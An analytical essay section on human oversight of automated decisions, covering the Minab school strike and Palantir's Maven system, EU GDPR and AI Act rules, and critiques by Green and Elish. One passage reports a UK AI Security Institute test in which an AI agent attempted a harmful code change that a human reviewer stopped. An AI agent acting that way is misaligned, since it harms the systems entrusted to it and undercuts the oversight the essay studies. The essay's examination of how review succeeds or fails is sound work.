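On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American missile strike hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, so most of what is known about the review comes from officials speaking to the press.

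American staff were meant to confirm that each target was a legitimate military site. They used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It also suggested which unit should strike a target and how.

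The information about the school was years old. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of an American press report, reports that the military had listed the site as a military facility. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Someone who checked the target against the main database would have found no discrepancy.

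Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites a Reuters finding that even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

How long anyone spent on this target is not public. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer because many people could work in parallel. The military had identified the Minab site years before the war, so a lack of time on the day can't explain why nobody had looked at it again since.

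The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for reasons of "expediency". The sources said the platform used to develop targets had built-in alerts. But according to the Chinese summary, some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. These accounts may refer to different software. If both are right, some people dismissed alerts while others assumed the information was sound because no alert appeared.

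#### Was the AI at fault?

Press accounts of the investigation attribute the strike to a combination of flawed intelligence, old images and excessive reliance on Maven, but some headlines put more of the blame on AI. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French account of Bloomberg's reporting, names Palantir's AI as the cause of the strike in its headline, though its text lists use of the system as one of several contributing factors.

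Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. In the Chinese summary, a spokesperson adds that the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in intelligence. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. Its article notes that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while this site was fixed and already on file. Lawfare argues that the problem is how the Defense Department selects targets, with or without AI.

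The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven, with Anthropic's model Claude embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that doesn't establish that AI suggested this target.

Palantir's position could be true even if staff relied too heavily on Maven. The system could have worked as designed while staff counted on it to check the age of the intelligence, which it was never designed to do. Each side could then truthfully say that this check was someone else's job.

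### Why cases can't give a failure rate

Published cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of reviews. They include only some of the failures and give almost no information about how many reviews took place. For example, nobody knows how many lawyers looked up every citation in an AI draft last month and deleted the ones that didn't exist.

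Even a change in the number of cases is hard to interpret. Suppose lawyers submit 100,000 filings drafted with AI in one quarter. The AI invents a citation in 2% of the drafts, the lawyers catch 80% of these, and courts write about half of the rest:

100,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 200 published cases

In the next quarter a better AI invents citations in only 1% of drafts, but the lawyers have grown complacent and catch just 60%:

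100,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 200 published cases

The count is the same, although the lawyers miss twice as large a share of the errors. The fall in Charlotin's figures could similarly come from better AI, more careful lawyers, or judges who no longer find the problem worth a written decision.

Cigna's records are unusual in giving the number of reviews, but they don't show how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. Appeals wouldn't settle this either, because patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than average. If 5% appealed, the outcomes for those people, about 15,000, would be weak evidence about the other 285,000.

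Successful reviews seldom become public. One exception is from July 2026, when a human reviewer stopped an AI agent from making a harmful code change during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had a reason to report this because it tests AI, but an ordinary company usually has no reason to report a successful review. This case and the failures described above show that review can succeed or fail, but we can't determine which is more common by counting public cases.

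### When European law counts a review as real

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. It covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as refusing them a loan. A company can still automate these decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

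Because of the word "solely", a company could try to avoid the article by paying someone to click "approve". The EU's data protection authorities rejected this in their 2018 guidelines, saying that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

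This European law doesn't cover American insurance claims, but Cigna's reviews are a useful test case. Its doctors had medical training and presumably the authority to approve a claim. If the former employees are right that the doctors didn't see patients' records, the reviews would still fail the European test.

In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what part Uber's staff had played in decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had taken part, but the court ruled that the company had not shown their role to be much more than symbolic. A company that relies on human review may therefore have to prove what its reviewers did, which is hard if it recorded only their approvals.

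#### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked the agency for details, but it gave only general information about its method, which it regarded as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision.

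The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with someone. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant couldn't demand an explanation of the score from the agency and the bank wouldn't have the information to explain it.

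Having a person at the end of the process therefore doesn't necessarily take the earlier automated step outside Article 22. But the court gave no figure for how much reliance counts as drawing strongly. A loan officer's high rate of agreement with the scores, like the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, wouldn't show whether she reads the files. A regulator would have to see how she handles scores that are known to be wrong.

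#### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR asks whether a person really took part in a decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include deciding who gets a job, a loan or a place at a university. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

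- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

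The GDPR and the AI Act create different incentives. A company can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a reviewer who really decides. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system remains high-risk however good the reviewer is, and the company must still provide for oversight.

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. Even if a developer provides clear instructions, a stop button and a warning about automation bias, people might still accept most of the system's errors. The word "effectively" could be read more strictly, as requiring the developer to have evidence that people using the system do catch errors, but regulators and courts have not settled this.

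The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so Article 14 would not apply to a European equivalent of Maven with no civilian use.

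### Does required oversight protect the system?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some demand that human involvement be "meaningful". His argument has three steps:

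1. The evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies expect of them.
2. The policies nonetheless make it acceptable to use flawed or controversial algorithms, because a person seems to be there to catch the mistakes.
3. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame that person instead of answering for their decision to use the algorithm.

Green's first step is too general. Allegheny's screeners, for example, compensated for many scores that were wrongly low, and law students with citations they could check caught most of an AI's errors. But his second step doesn't require every reviewer to fail, because it applies wherever an agency assumes that review will succeed and never finds out whether it does.

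Cigna illustrates that step, though it is a company and not a government. Van Terheyden's letter carried a doctor's signature, so he took the refusal for a clinical decision by someone who knew nothing about him. According to the former employees, the refusal came from an automatic mismatch with a list.

It is harder to show that oversight rules cause organisations to adopt bad algorithms. An agency under pressure to save money might buy the same software without such a rule and run it with no human oversight. The 41 policies Green reviewed show what governments require, but not what they would have bought without those requirements.

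Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. The public could then review that justification through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead. This would also let people question the objective, which a reviewer of single cases can't do.

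#### Blame for the nearest operator

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) explains how the blame in Green's third step reaches the reviewer. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, and that this protects the system.

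One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, because the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, though the panel's designers had given the operators misleading information. An accounts clerk who releases a fraudulent payment because the screen says "matched" could be in a similar position.

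Elish's account fits some of the documented cases better than others. The Romanian lawyer controlled her filing and could easily check it, so it was fair to hold her responsible. In Delaware, the local lawyer was closest to the court but had the least time, and the judge spared him the fine. The plaintiffs in California are suing Cigna, which designed the process, rather than the doctors who signed the letters.

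It is too early to say whether Minab is an example of what Elish describes. If the Pentagon blames the staff who approved the target on the day, it might overlook those who left the analyst's note in a disconnected system or ignored warnings about old intelligence. But "human error" could also refer to senior officials' decisions, and blaming them would not fit Elish's description.

### Keeping the duty and testing the review

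The Cigna case also gives a reason to keep the legal duty to review. Judge Drozd let claims proceed partly because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. Without a duty to review, patients and regulators could have argued that the list was wrong, but not that a doctor should have read the file.

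A regulator could keep the duty to review and add a test of whether the review works. For example, it could require an insurer to mix 50 claims that independent doctors have agreed are valid into the refusals a medical director receives over a month. If she signs all 50 refusals, her review is almost certainly nominal, because a doctor who caught even 6% of such errors would sign them all less than one time in twenty. If she stops 35, her estimated catch rate is 70%, give or take about 13 percentage points. The insurer would cancel the planted refusals before any letters went out.

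As with the invoice clerk's planted errors, the test should also count the valid refusals that the reviewer reverses. The planted claims must resemble the software's real mistakes, or she might learn to recognise them. The regulator could reduce this risk by having independent doctors redo a random sample of the refusals she signed.

Such a test would answer only part of Green's objection. It would show whether a reviewer catches wrong refusals under the insurer's existing policy, but not whether the insurer should have that policy. Green also wants evidence before an agency starts using an algorithm, and planted claims can measure a reviewer only after she has started work. An insurer could first run a trial on old claims, and the regulator could later suspend the software if the results in real use were much worse than in the trial.

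Planted errors would be harder to use in war, because nobody can safely put a school on a list of real targets. The military could still use them in exercises, and it could investigate what it actually hit. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. He said militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask developers for them.
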